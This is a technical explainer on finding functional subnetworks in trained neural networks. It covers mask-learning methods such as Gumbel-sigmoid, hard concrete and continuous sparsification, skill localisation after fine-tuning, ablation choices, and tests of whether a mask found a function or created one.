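# Finding the parts of a trained neural network that carry out a function: subnetworks, compositional structure and skill localisation

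## What a functional subnetwork is

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers over many examples until the network does well at some task. The trained network can then, for example, add, sort photographs or finish sentences, although no engineer specified how. A functional subnetwork is a subset of the numbers in a trained network that carries out one particular job, such as addition in a network that does several kinds of arithmetic, or detecting a plural subject in one that judges grammar. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers need only design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Searching for functional subnetworks is one way to find out what those mechanisms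 are.

### Weights, neurons, layers and heads

The network's adjustable numbers are called weights, and most of them belong to connections between neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before, and the last layer gives the answer. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation, which changes with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

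Networks arrange these pieces in different ways. A convolutional network, common in image work, slides small filters across a picture, and each filter produces a channel, which is a map of where its pattern occurs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions, followed by a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately. "Unit" is the general word for a component larger than a single weight, such as a neuron, channel or head.

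Language models usually go through two rounds of training. In pretraining, developers train the network on a very large body of text, typically by having it predict missing or upcoming words. In fine-tuning, they continue training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative.

### A part defined by what it does

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, define a functional module as a subset of weights responsible for a particular "target functionality", such as one subtask of the task that the network learned. This functionality is called the target function, and the trained network under study is called the base model. A binary mask marks the subnetwork by assigning a one to each weight in it and a zero to every other weight. Coarser searches mask whole units instead. The base model's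 weights stay fixed while researchers optimise the mask. If θ is the list of weights and m is the mask, the subnetwork runs with the weights m ⊙ θ, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The inverted mask, 1 − m, removes the subnetwork and keeps the rest of the network. Removing part of a network by setting it to zero or to some average value is called ablation.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of studying a network's insides. A researcher can take the network apart and ask what each piece does, or can start with a role and look for the piece that fills it. The search for functional subnetworks takes the second approach, which neuroscientists have long used. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes their procedure. Volunteers read stories that require some ability, such as working out what another person believes, and closely matched stories that do not. Researchers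 attribute the ability to the regions that are active only for the stories that require it. A drawback of this approach is that someone must name the function in advance.

An older definition of a network's parts starts from the wiring. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) treats a network as modular if its pattern of connections lets one divide it into subnetworks. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) used a small network to test whether this definition picks out the same parts as one based on function. Their network had two modules of 25 neurons, each with dense connections inside. Each module received its own picture of a handwritten digit, and to solve the task the two needed to share only one bit, about whether the digits were odd or even. Béna and Goodman then varied p, the fraction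 of possible connections between the modules that existed. For this design, the usual measure of modular wiring is Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no connections between the modules remain. Even at Q above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections existed, the modules specialised only weakly in their own digits. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. This is a toy network, but its conditions were close to the most favourable possible for a match between wiring and function.

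Csordás and colleagues have a further objection to any method that sorts neurons into groups. In their view, a neuron can be a mere "wire". The computation happens in the weights, and two computations can pass through the same neuron while using different weights. Their example is the LSTM, a recurrent network in which special neurons called gates control what enters and leaves the memory. The current input can drive a gate through one set of weights, and the memory can drive the same gate through another. Someone who watched only the gates would wrongly conclude that the two cases share their machinery, because they use the same gate but different weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore search weight by weight.

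Two functions may be separable in a network even when no separate sets of neurons can be found for them. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse to be natural parts. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, nevertheless found separable functions in recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. They used a test from neurology, the double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another part impairs B and spares A. For two tasks with no computation in common, ablating the neurons that seemed to belong to each task gave a dissociation score of 0.00 in one type of network. But a layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a function may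 occupy directions that run diagonally to those axes. When Saha and colleagues rotated the axes before ablating, the score rose to 0.37, and with a more flexible linear transformation it reached 0.47.

### Does a network break a task into parts?

Much of the interest in functional subnetworks comes from an old dispute over whether neural networks build complex abilities out of simpler ones. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) illustrates the question with a task in which a network receives four pictures, each showing two shapes. In three of them, one shape lies inside the other and touches it. The network must pick out the fourth, in which at least one of these conditions fails.

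It could do so by storing something like a template of "inside and touching" and choosing the picture that matches worst. Or one part could check for "inside", another for "touching", and a later step could combine the results. Lepori and colleagues call this second arrangement structural compositionality, meaning that the network solves a compound task with separable parts, one for each subtask. We can test for this structure because a network that has it should contain a subnetwork that detects when the shapes touch but neither is inside the other, and fails to detect when one is inside the other but does not touch it. Ablating this subnetwork from the base model should leave a network with the reverse pattern. If the network has learned only the conjunction, no such subnetwork should exist, and ablation should hurt both checks equally.

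Specialisation and reuse are two related but narrower properties. Specialisation means that different functions use different weights, as when the check for "inside" and the check for "touching" do not overlap. Changing the weights for one function then cannot damage another. Reuse means that one function, needed in several places, uses the same weights each time. If a network has to check for touching in both the left and right halves of a picture, reuse lets one checker serve both halves and learn from the examples in both. Without reuse, training has to produce the same checker twice. Csordás and colleagues illustrate reuse with a network that computes a × b and (c + d) × e. It could send both through a single multiplier, and would then multiply correctly over a wider range of inputs than it would learn from either expression alone. They also warn against confusing reuse with composition,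 since a network may combine separate parts and still hold duplicate copies of one of them, or it may reuse weights without composing anything.

The usual behavioural test is for compositional generalisation, which is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar elements. Passing it does not show whether a network uses two separate checks or a template. Suppose the training pictures never included a shape that was inside another without touching it. A network with two separate checks should reject such a picture, but a network with a template may also reject it because the picture matches the template badly. Failing the test is not decisive either. Lepori and colleagues argue that a system that represents colour and shape separately may still label a blue circle as red if it assigns blue a low probability.

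Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so that the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Both networks draw the same skull, but one came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from conventional training on that image. Their individual neurons look radically different. The evolved network comes close to having one component for each regularity in the image, while the conventional one has scattered and duplicated the regularities and mixed them with one another. Kumar and colleagues compare this to spaghetti code, with the same logic pasted into many files. A single small image is a long way from a language model, and they offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis. But if networks of any size can behave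 identically on every possible input and still differ this much inside, behavioural tests cannot establish how a network is organised, and one has to examine its internals.

Whether structure of this kind actually helps a network to generalise is a further question, which Lepori and colleagues leave to future work.

### Where does fine-tuning put a new skill?

The other main use of these searches is to find which weights carry a skill that a model gained through fine-tuning. For example, a pretrained language model that cannot reliably sort reviews into positive and negative can do so after a short round of fine-tuning. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) named this problem "skill localization" in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. By a skill, they mean the ability to perform one fine-tuning task.

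Fine-tuning can change hundreds of millions of weights, so one might expect the new skill to be spread thinly across all of them. Researchers can test this because they have a copy of the network from before fine-tuning, which they lack for a network trained in one go. They can calculate the exact change in every weight and investigate which changes matter. The largest changes are not necessarily the most important. Finding the ones that matter would be useful because training on a new task often destroys earlier skills. If a skill sits in a small, known set of weights, developers could protect those weights while training the rest.

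### Sufficient and necessary

Calling a part of a network "responsible" for a function can mean that the part is sufficient, so it performs the function without the rest of the network, or that it is necessary, so the function fails without it. A part of a neural network can easily have one property without the other, although the two often go together in everyday machines. Much confusion comes from testing for one and claiming the other.

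A small network has an output that should switch on when one shape lies inside another. Two identical paths, A and B, each detect this and send a 1 to the output, which switches on if it receives a total of 1 or more. The output still works without B, so A is sufficient. It also works without A, so A is not necessary. The same is true of B, so neither path is necessary even though nothing else in the network does the job. If the threshold is raised to 2 and the paths stay the same, removing either path stops the output from switching on, so each path is now necessary and neither is sufficient.

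*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these arrangements OR and AND gates, and adds a third, the ADDER, where the contributions sum.

| How the output combines A and B | Keep only A | Remove only A | What A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: a total of 1 is enough | works | works | sufficient, not necessary |
| AND: needs a total of 2 | fails | fails | necessary, not sufficient |
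| ADDER: passes on the sum | weakened | weakened | a contributor, neither in full |

The distinction matters because most searches look for the smallest part of the network that can still perform the function. Chen and colleagues show that such a search has to keep both paths of an AND gate but only one path of an OR gate, and which one it keeps may vary from run to run. A search for the smallest part whose removal stops the function has to find both paths of the OR gate but can stop after one path of the AND gate. In the language models that Chen and colleagues examined, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, so structures like the two-path network do occur in real models.

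*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, checked for backups directly in four models. It deleted the connections of the part already found, repeated the search on what remained, and recovered almost nothing that worked. This is decent evidence against a second compact path, but the study acknowledges that it does not exclude a diffuse path or one that a different search objective would reveal.

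Sufficiency also depends on what surrounds the part. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, note that ablating a part of a full model can never establish that it is sufficient, because the part may rely on computation elsewhere in the model. Setting everything outside the part to zero is a severe test. Panigrahi and colleagues use a much milder one, setting everything else to its pretrained value. A few changed weights may be enough to turn a pretrained model into a sentiment classifier, yet be useless without the knowledge of English stored in the other weights.

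### Three founding studies, and two neighbouring projects

Three studies shaped this research. Csordás and colleagues trained masks over individual weights to test whether ordinary networks develop specialised parts and reuse them. Lepori and colleagues looked for subnetworks that compute the subtasks of compound image and language tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues introduced grafting to locate skills learned during fine-tuning. Grafting copies the fine-tuned values of a chosen set of weights into the pretrained model.

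All three examine networks that nobody designed to be modular. Other work builds the modules in, with explicit mechanisms that route each input to one component or another. Csordás and colleagues observe that this work tacitly assumes networks will not become modular by themselves. Searching trained networks for modules is a way to test that assumption.

The search also resembles pruning, the removal of weights to make a model smaller or faster, and borrows much of its technique. But pruning aims to preserve the original model's behaviour, while the search for a functional subnetwork aims to isolate one function, even if everything else breaks. Chang and Bergen, for example, searched language models for the part that predicts each token from only the token before it. Such a subnetwork would be a poor compressed model, because it follows a crude rule that the full models had long since improved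 on. In a model with a billion weights, the subnetwork's errors had a correlation of 0.987 with those of the crude rule, compared with 0.632 for the whole model.

Some pruning research also retrains the remaining weights. "Lottery ticket" studies, for instance, look for a sparse subnetwork that can match the original network after fresh training. Panigrahi and colleagues avoid retraining because it can change the mechanism, and the result would then describe what those weights can learn instead of what they were doing. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a sparse mask, by itself, does not establish that a model contains causally independent modules.

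## Learning a mask over frozen weights

The search for a functional subnetwork starts from a trained base model and a dataset that calls on only the target function. To find the part that adds in a network that both adds and multiplies, for example, researchers use only the addition problems, and look for the smallest mask with which the network still solves them. As a formula, they choose the mask m, with every entry either 0 or 1, that minimises

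L(m ⊙ θ) + λ × (number of ones in m)

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the masked network's answers are on the chosen dataset, and λ is the penalty for each weight kept. The weights θ stay fixed, so the search can change the network only by removing parts of it. Without the second term, the search could return a mask that keeps every weight and so locates nothing. Csordás and colleagues always take the dataset from the network's training data, so that the masked network only has to do what the base model has already learned. Other losses can be used, such as the contrastive loss in circuit probing, which compares internal activations instead of final answers.

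Nobody can try every mask, because each additional weight doubles the number of masks. A tiny network with 300 weights has 2^300 masks, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that many of these studies use, has 124.5 million weights. Deleting each weight on its own and recording the damage would take less compute, but it would miss both paths of an OR gate, because either path alone is enough.

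Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work directly on a mask entry that can only be 0 or 1, because the entry can't be changed slightly. The usual solution is to give each entry a real number that gradient descent can adjust, and a rule that turns this number into a 0 or a 1 by the end. Three such rules are common.

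### Gumbel-sigmoid sampling

Csordás and colleagues in effect keep or drop each weight at random, and training adjusts the probability of keeping it. Each weight has a number l, called a logit, and is kept with probability σ(l). The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Each weight starts with a keep probability of 0.9, so its logit starts at ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.197.

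At each training step, the program draws two random numbers for each weight, U1 and U2, uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes

s = σ((l − log(log U1 / log U2)) / τ)

The weight stays for this step if s is above 0.5. The temperature τ controls how strongly s tends towards 0 or 1, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose l is 2.197 and the draws are U1 = 0.3 and U2 = 0.6. The ratio log U1 / log U2 is 2.357, and its logarithm is 0.857. Subtracting this from 2.197 leaves 1.340, so s = 0.79 and the weight stays. With U1 = 0.02 and U2 = 0.9, the same steps give 2.197 − 3.614 = −1.417, so s = 0.20 and the weight is removed for this step.

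The formula gives the coin exactly the right odds, because s exceeds 0.5 with probability σ(l) at any temperature. This happens exactly when U1 is greater than U2 raised to the power e^l. In the example e^l is 9, and for two uniform draws the probability that U1 > U2^9 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Checking whether a single uniform draw is below 0.9 would give the same odds, but the result would jump from 0 to 1 with no slope for gradient descent to use, whereas s changes smoothly with l.

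The cut at 0.5 brings the jump back, and a device called the straight-through estimator gets around it:

b = [1(s > 0.5) − s]_stop + s

The term 1(s > 0.5) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the program treats everything inside the brackets marked "stop" as a constant when it calculates gradients. The two copies of s cancel when b is computed, so b is exactly 0 or 1 and the network runs with a binary mask. Only the last s contributes to the gradient, so the logit is updated as though the mask were smooth. This gradient is an approximation, but Csordás and colleagues point out that its errors do not build up from layer to layer, because the masks act directly on the weights and any path that a gradient takes crosses at most one of these thresholds. They also split each batch of examples into four to eight parts and sample a new mask for each part, which makes the gradient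 less noisy.

Their penalty is α times the sum of the logits, rather than a count of the kept weights, where α plays the role of λ. Its slope is the same for every logit, so it pushes them all down equally and constantly, and only the logits of weights that help with the target function are also pushed up. After training, the mask is no longer sampled at random and keeps every weight with σ(l) > 0.5.

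This threshold is safe if nearly all the keep probabilities have moved close to 0 or 1, as they usually did. Csordás and colleagues report one case where it failed, in a network trained to turn short commands into sequences of actions. The network's word representations were much larger than a vocabulary of 13 input tokens required, so it had many interchangeable ways to pass the words to its next layer, each with a low probability of being sampled. The threshold then deleted all the connections into that layer. Shrinking each word representation to 16 numbers solved the problem.

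Because the method is random, a second search could return a different mask. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained ten image classifiers and, for ten pairs of classes in each, searched twice for the weights that handle the pair. They compared the two masks by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. The average IoU was 93%. A network with many duplicate parts would score lower even if the search worked perfectly, since each run could keep a different copy.

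The recipe is still in use. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to models that process sound. This method learns Gumbel-sigmoid masks for individual weights and for the connections between larger components at the same time.

### The hard concrete distribution

A second rule, also from pruning research, lets the mask take fractional values during training but makes exact zeros and ones common. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used it to look for grammatical abilities in BERT, an early language model. With l again as the adjustable number, τ as the temperature and U as a single uniform draw, the rule is

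S = σ((l + log(U / (1 − U))) / τ)

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × S − 0.1))

S follows the same distribution as s in the Gumbel-sigmoid method. The second line stretches S from the interval (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1) and clips the result to [0, 1], so every S below 1/12 becomes exactly 0 and every S above 11/12 becomes exactly 1. With a temperature of 0.66, a common choice, a weight whose l is 0 gets a mask value of exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and a value in between in the remaining 66%.

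Z changes smoothly with l wherever it is a fraction, so no straight-through approximation is needed. However, the training loss is computed on a network with some weights multiplied by fractions, which is not the network that the final mask will produce. The penalty is the probability that Z is not zero, σ(l + 2.40τ), averaged over all the weights, which makes it closer to the original objective than a sum of logits. Multiplying it by the number of weights gives the expected number that survive. Cao and colleagues keep the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half and then hold it at its maximum, which allows some time to identify the weights that matter before keeping them is penalised.

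### Continuous sparsification

Lepori and colleagues use a third rule, which involves no random draws. Each weight has an adjustable number s, and its mask value is σ(βs). β grows exponentially with each pass over the data until it reaches 200, which gradually turns a soft mask into a hard one. For a weight with s = 0.02, the mask value is σ(0.02) = 0.505 at β = 1, σ(1) = 0.731 at β = 50, and σ(4) = 0.982 at β = 200. For a weight with s = −0.02, it falls from 0.495 to 0.018. After 90 passes, a step function replaces the sigmoid, and the mask keeps every weight whose s is positive.

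Small differences in s therefore determine the final mask, but gradient descent can move s across zero for most of the training run, while the mask is still soft. By the time β reaches 200, a weight with s = 0.1 has a mask value so close to 1 that the gradient with respect to s has almost vanished. The early phase is also the least realistic, because the network runs with all its masked weights at about half strength.

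Lepori and colleagues chose this method because, in earlier pruning work, it had produced smaller and more accurate subnetworks than random sampling. The version used for pruning trained the weights along with the mask.

Later comparisons disagree about which masking method works best. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, masked the connections between components of GPT-2 small and found better subnetworks with their own sampling scheme than with hard concrete masks. Their scheme samples fractional mask values most often for the connections whose inclusion is least certain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used a step function with a smooth substitute for its gradient, and found that hard concrete masks did no better. But the method that has since been applied to a model with 8 billion weights uses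 hard concrete masks. These studies differ in their networks, tasks and choice of what to mask, so the ranking may well depend on the setting.

### Why the final mask is binary

All three methods end with a binary mask of zeros and ones, although a fractional mask would be easier to train. Csordás and colleagues reject fractional masks because they can rescale the weights and so change the network's function. If a neuron computes x + y, a binary mask can leave x + y, x, y or nothing, but a fractional mask can also produce 0.5x + 0.9y or any other mixture with factors between 0 and 1. With millions of these factors, training could create a function that the network never had, and locating that function would be meaningless.

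The same freedom is useful for teaching a model a new task. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) adapts models that handle both images and text by learning binary or fractional masks over their frozen weights. If choosing which weights to delete is enough to adapt a model to a new task, then good performance under a binary mask does not prove that the base model already performed the task the way the masked model does. Masks can extract some ability even from networks with random weights.

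### Choosing the penalty

The strength of the penalty can decide a study's conclusion. If it is too weak, masks keep weights that the function does not need, so the masks for two functions overlap heavily and the network appears to have no separate parts. If it is too strong, the search removes weights that the function needs, and accuracy falls.

Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the network's full task, where most of the useful weights should survive. They raise α until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it slightly until the masked network recovers adequate accuracy, such as 95% of the original. They use this value for the subtasks. In their arithmetic experiments, the exact value made little difference, and a value chosen for a network with layers of 800 neurons also worked for one with layers of 2,000. A network that is too small for its task shares more weights between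 functions, whatever the penalty.

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) search language models using a penalty weight λ between 0 and 1, and multiply the terms for accuracy by 1 − λ. Performance held steady up to λ = 0.975 in GPT-2 and about 0.85 in Llama-3.2-1B, then fell sharply. A value that works for one model could therefore make the search fail in another.

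One can also fix the mask's size or the subnetwork's loss directly, instead of setting a penalty on size. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* gives every weight a score and removes an exact share of the lowest-scoring ones, so the size of the mask is known from the start. Gao and colleagues fix the loss the subnetwork must reach, and after training they search for the smallest number of components that reaches it. They still had to retune the other settings for every combination of model and task, with 256 trial runs each. Early trials usually gave poor results and late ones much better, so a single run with default settings could badly overestimate the size of a subnetwork.

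Lepori and colleagues keep λ at 10^−8 and vary other settings, including the starting value of s and the layer where masking begins. Among the resulting subnetworks that reach at least 90% accuracy on their subtask, they choose the one whose removal harms performance on that subtask most relative to the other subtask. This is a sensible way to find a separable part if one exists, but it biases the result towards the hypothesis under test, because they pick the candidate that looks most separable. Choosing on validation examples guards against flukes in the test data but does not remove this bias.

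### Weights, neurons or activations

A mask can have one entry for each weight or one for each group of weights. Cao and colleagues mask 72 matrices in BERT, each 768 by 768. A mask over single weights has about 42.5 million entries, one over neurons has 55,296, and one over whole matrices has 72.

Csordás and colleagues prefer to mask single weights, because separate computations can share a neuron and masking whole neurons would not separate them. But Haider and colleagues point out that a mask over weights seldom removes a complete neuron, since a neuron stays active as long as one of its incoming connections survives. Such a mask may delete most of the weights and leave nearly every neuron in place. They instead give separate mask entries to whole blocks, attention heads and neurons, and train all the entries together. Removing a block also removes everything inside it. On a task where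 GPT-2 must complete a sentence with a year later than the one given, their subnetwork needed only 9 of the model's 144 attention heads. Their method is better for finding a short list of components to examine, but it cannot tell apart two functions that share a neuron and differ in their connections.

Researchers who mask neurons often mask activations rather than weights. Setting a neuron's activation to zero has the same effect as deleting all its outgoing weights. Deleting its incoming weights is slightly different, because a neuron usually has a bias, a constant added to its input, which can keep it active even with no input. Lepori and colleagues never mask biases.

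Masks can also work at a level between single weights and whole neurons. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) masks only the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, as grafting does, and uses one gate for each row of a weight matrix and one for each column. A change is kept only if the gates for its row and column are both open. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns therefore needs 8,192 gates instead of 16.8 million mask entries, but the mask can select only certain rectangular patterns.

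### What replaces a removed part

Csordás, Lepori, Cao and their colleagues all set the removed weights to zero, but the rest of the network may never have received a zero from those connections. If a connection delivers a value of about 5 for every input, it carries no information, but the next neuron has adapted to receiving it. Deleting the connection lowers that neuron's total by about 5 and may spoil its output. A search that deletes weights may therefore have to keep some that only supply a constant the next neuron relies on.

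Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's activation. In deletion, the network loses the component's information about the current input. In spoofing, the replacement value gives later layers false information, so they may process the input as if it were a different one or unlike anything in training. Only deletion reflects what the component contributes. To minimise spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage, starting from the component's average activation and improving it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, allows up to 1,000 steps for the calculation.

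They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "Tom". For the median component, replacing it with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33% as much as replacing it with the average. So about nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement.

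A popular compromise is to freeze each removed neuron at its average activation, which Gao and colleagues take over the whole pretraining data. Haider and colleagues think that both zeros and averages push the network into unfamiliar states, where training the mask may produce a new solution instead of finding the one the model normally uses. They instead insert activations from a run on a slightly altered prompt. If the original prompt mentions a war that began in 1950, the altered one might use 1901, which makes nearly any later year acceptable. The inserted values are realistic and push the model towards a different answer.

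But this method misses anything that the two prompts have in common. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model that has to remember whether a variable in a computer program holds a set or a piece of text. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the part that copies the name behaves identically in both, and "removing" it has no effect. In their early experiments, altered prompts made it easier to get good scores but gave unsatisfying subnetworks. Altered prompts find the parts that distinguish one answer from the other, while averages find more of what the model needs to answer at all. Averages are therefore a better test of whether a subnetwork is sufficient, though Gao and colleagues concede that they are a milder test than inserting activations from randomly chosen inputs.

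### What a search costs

Training one mask can take about as long as training the network. In their arithmetic experiments, Csordás and colleagues trained the network for 20,000 steps and each mask for another 20,000. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small translation model for 500 passes over its data and each mask for 300 passes over a different dataset.

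Learning masks takes a lot of compute because the training is repeated many times. Lepori and colleagues needed about one hour per mask on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. But they tried 2 learning rates, 4 starting values and 3 choices of where to begin masking, for 3 copies of each network and 34 combinations of network type and subtask. That makes 2,448 masks, or about 102 days on a single card. The main results took roughly another 300 GPU-hours.

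*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) is a free Python library for running such a search on a modest scale. It works with models in the Hugging Face Transformers collection, including BERT, GPT-2 and several image networks. It offers hard concrete masks and continuous sparsification, over weights or neurons, and maps where one or two subnetworks lie in each layer. It also includes magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, as a baseline that a learned mask should beat.

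Memory is the main obstacle to learning masks for large language models. A mask over single weights needs an adjustable number for every maskable weight, and training requires storing further information about each number. Haider and colleagues avoid this by masking components and neurons instead, which takes only 55,465 numbers in GPT-2 small. They compared their method with DiscoGP and with two methods that select connections between components: Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the connections, and edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of each connection from a single gradient calculation.

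| Method | What it selects | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | blocks, heads and neurons | 350 | 6,270 |
| DiscoGP | weights and connections | 2,926 | 17,633 |
| Edge Pruning | connections | 2,756 | 33,354 |
| Edge attribution patching | connections | 21 | 72,794 |

The last memory figure is so high partly because that method loaded the entire dataset at once, which it does not need to do. The method is fast, but on the task with Anna and Tom its subnetwork never gave the right answer, whereas the three learned masks scored between 93% and 96%. Gao and colleagues likewise found that learned masks gave much smaller subnetworks than picking components by their gradients.

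With these savings, Haider and colleagues could search Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on a single graphics card with 40 GB of memory. For the same task, they removed 91% of its attention heads but only 28% of its blocks of ordinary neurons. Five searches of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B from different random starting points selected nearly the same heads. However, their masks do not show which of the remaining components exchange information. A mask over the individual weights of such a model would also still need billions of adjustable numbers.

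## Testing whether a mask found a function or created one

A mask search almost always returns a subnetwork. Given a set of addition problems, it deletes weights to lower the loss as far as possible, whether or not the base model has a part that adds. High accuracy on those problems is therefore weak evidence by itself that such a part exists. After the search, researchers test the subnetwork and the rest of the network, and measure how far the masks for different functions overlap.

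### Running the subnetwork and the rest of the network

Suppose a network performs two functions, A and B, and a researcher trains a mask on A alone. Csordás and colleagues run the subnetwork on both functions, then invert the mask and run the remaining weights on both. If A has its own weights, the four runs should give these results:

| Run | Expected result | What it supports | What the opposite result would suggest |
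|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork on A | works | the subnetwork is sufficient for A | the search failed, perhaps because the penalty was too strong |
| Subnetwork on B | fails | B needs weights outside the subnetwork | A and B use the same machinery, or the penalty was too weak |
| Inverted mask on A | fails | the network needs some of the removed weights for A | the remaining weights hold another copy of A |
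| Inverted mask on B | works | B can do without the removed weights | A and B share weights that B needs |

The inverted mask's success on B is probably the most informative result, because the search did not optimise for it. The search rewards good answers on A and penalises every weight kept, so a subnetwork that performs A and fails at B is unsurprising. The inverted network contains only the weights the search left out. If it can no longer perform A but still performs B, then B does not depend on the weights selected for A.

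This test works only if the two functions share no weights. If A and B have different hidden layers but send their answers through the same output weights, the inverted mask deletes those weights and B fails too. To avoid this, Csordás and colleagues sometimes invert the mask only in the hidden layers. In the input and output layers they apply a mask trained on the full task, which keeps the connections that either function needs.

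Removing a part of a network can break a function even if that part holds nothing specific to the function. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons largely by how much removing them hurt performance. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effect also held on new questions. But the neurons' activations hardly changed from one question to the next, and replacing them with activations from a question about another capital had almost no effect. The model relied on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city. Yavuz could detect this by comparing activations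 across questions, but not by comparing the selected neurons with random ones.

### Measuring overlap

Besides IoU, Csordás and colleagues use intersection over minimum (IoMin), which divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoMin = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

If a mask of 100 weights and a mask of 380 weights share 80, together they use 100 + 380 − 80 = 400 different weights, so IoU is 80/400 = 0.20 and IoMin is 80/100 = 0.80. The high IoMin shows that most of the smaller mask lies inside the larger one, though the low IoU could suggest that the two are mostly separate. With masks of these sizes, IoU could not exceed 100/380, or about 0.26, even if the larger mask contained all of the smaller one.

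Neither number means much without a reference level. In a network of 475 weights, random masks of 100 and 380 weights would share 100 × 380 / 475 = 80 weights on average, so the overlap in the example would be what is expected by chance. In a network of 38,000 weights, they would share one weight on average, so an overlap of 80 would be strong evidence of common machinery. Searching twice for the same function gives a reference for the highest overlap to expect, since even those two masks may not agree perfectly.

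It is also often unclear how much two functions should overlap in a good solution. Different functions may reasonably share the step that reads the input, for example. Csordás and colleagues therefore base most of their conclusions on changes in accuracy, and advise drawing conclusions from overlap only when it is far from a reference score.

### Functions made from random weights

The main objection to mask searches is that deleting weights can give an untrained network new abilities. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained only masks for networks with random, untrained weights. The masked networks correctly classified 95.3% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 65.4% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing gives 10%. Training the weights of the same networks instead gave 97.7% and 75.4%.

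Two adjustments nearly closed the gap. Zhou and colleagues replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign, and scaled up each layer to compensate for the deleted weights. The best masks then reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST, slightly more than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the best masks for a deeper network reached 76.5%, against 78.3% for training. Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is itself a form of training. Many weights shrink towards zero during ordinary training, and a mask that deletes those weights moves them all the way to zero.

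Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, obtained a similar result on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. They gave every weight a score, kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer, and trained only the scores. In an untrained Wide ResNet-50, an image network, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights with an accuracy of 73.3%. A trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy. The random network had to be much larger than the trained one, with about 69 million weights before masking.

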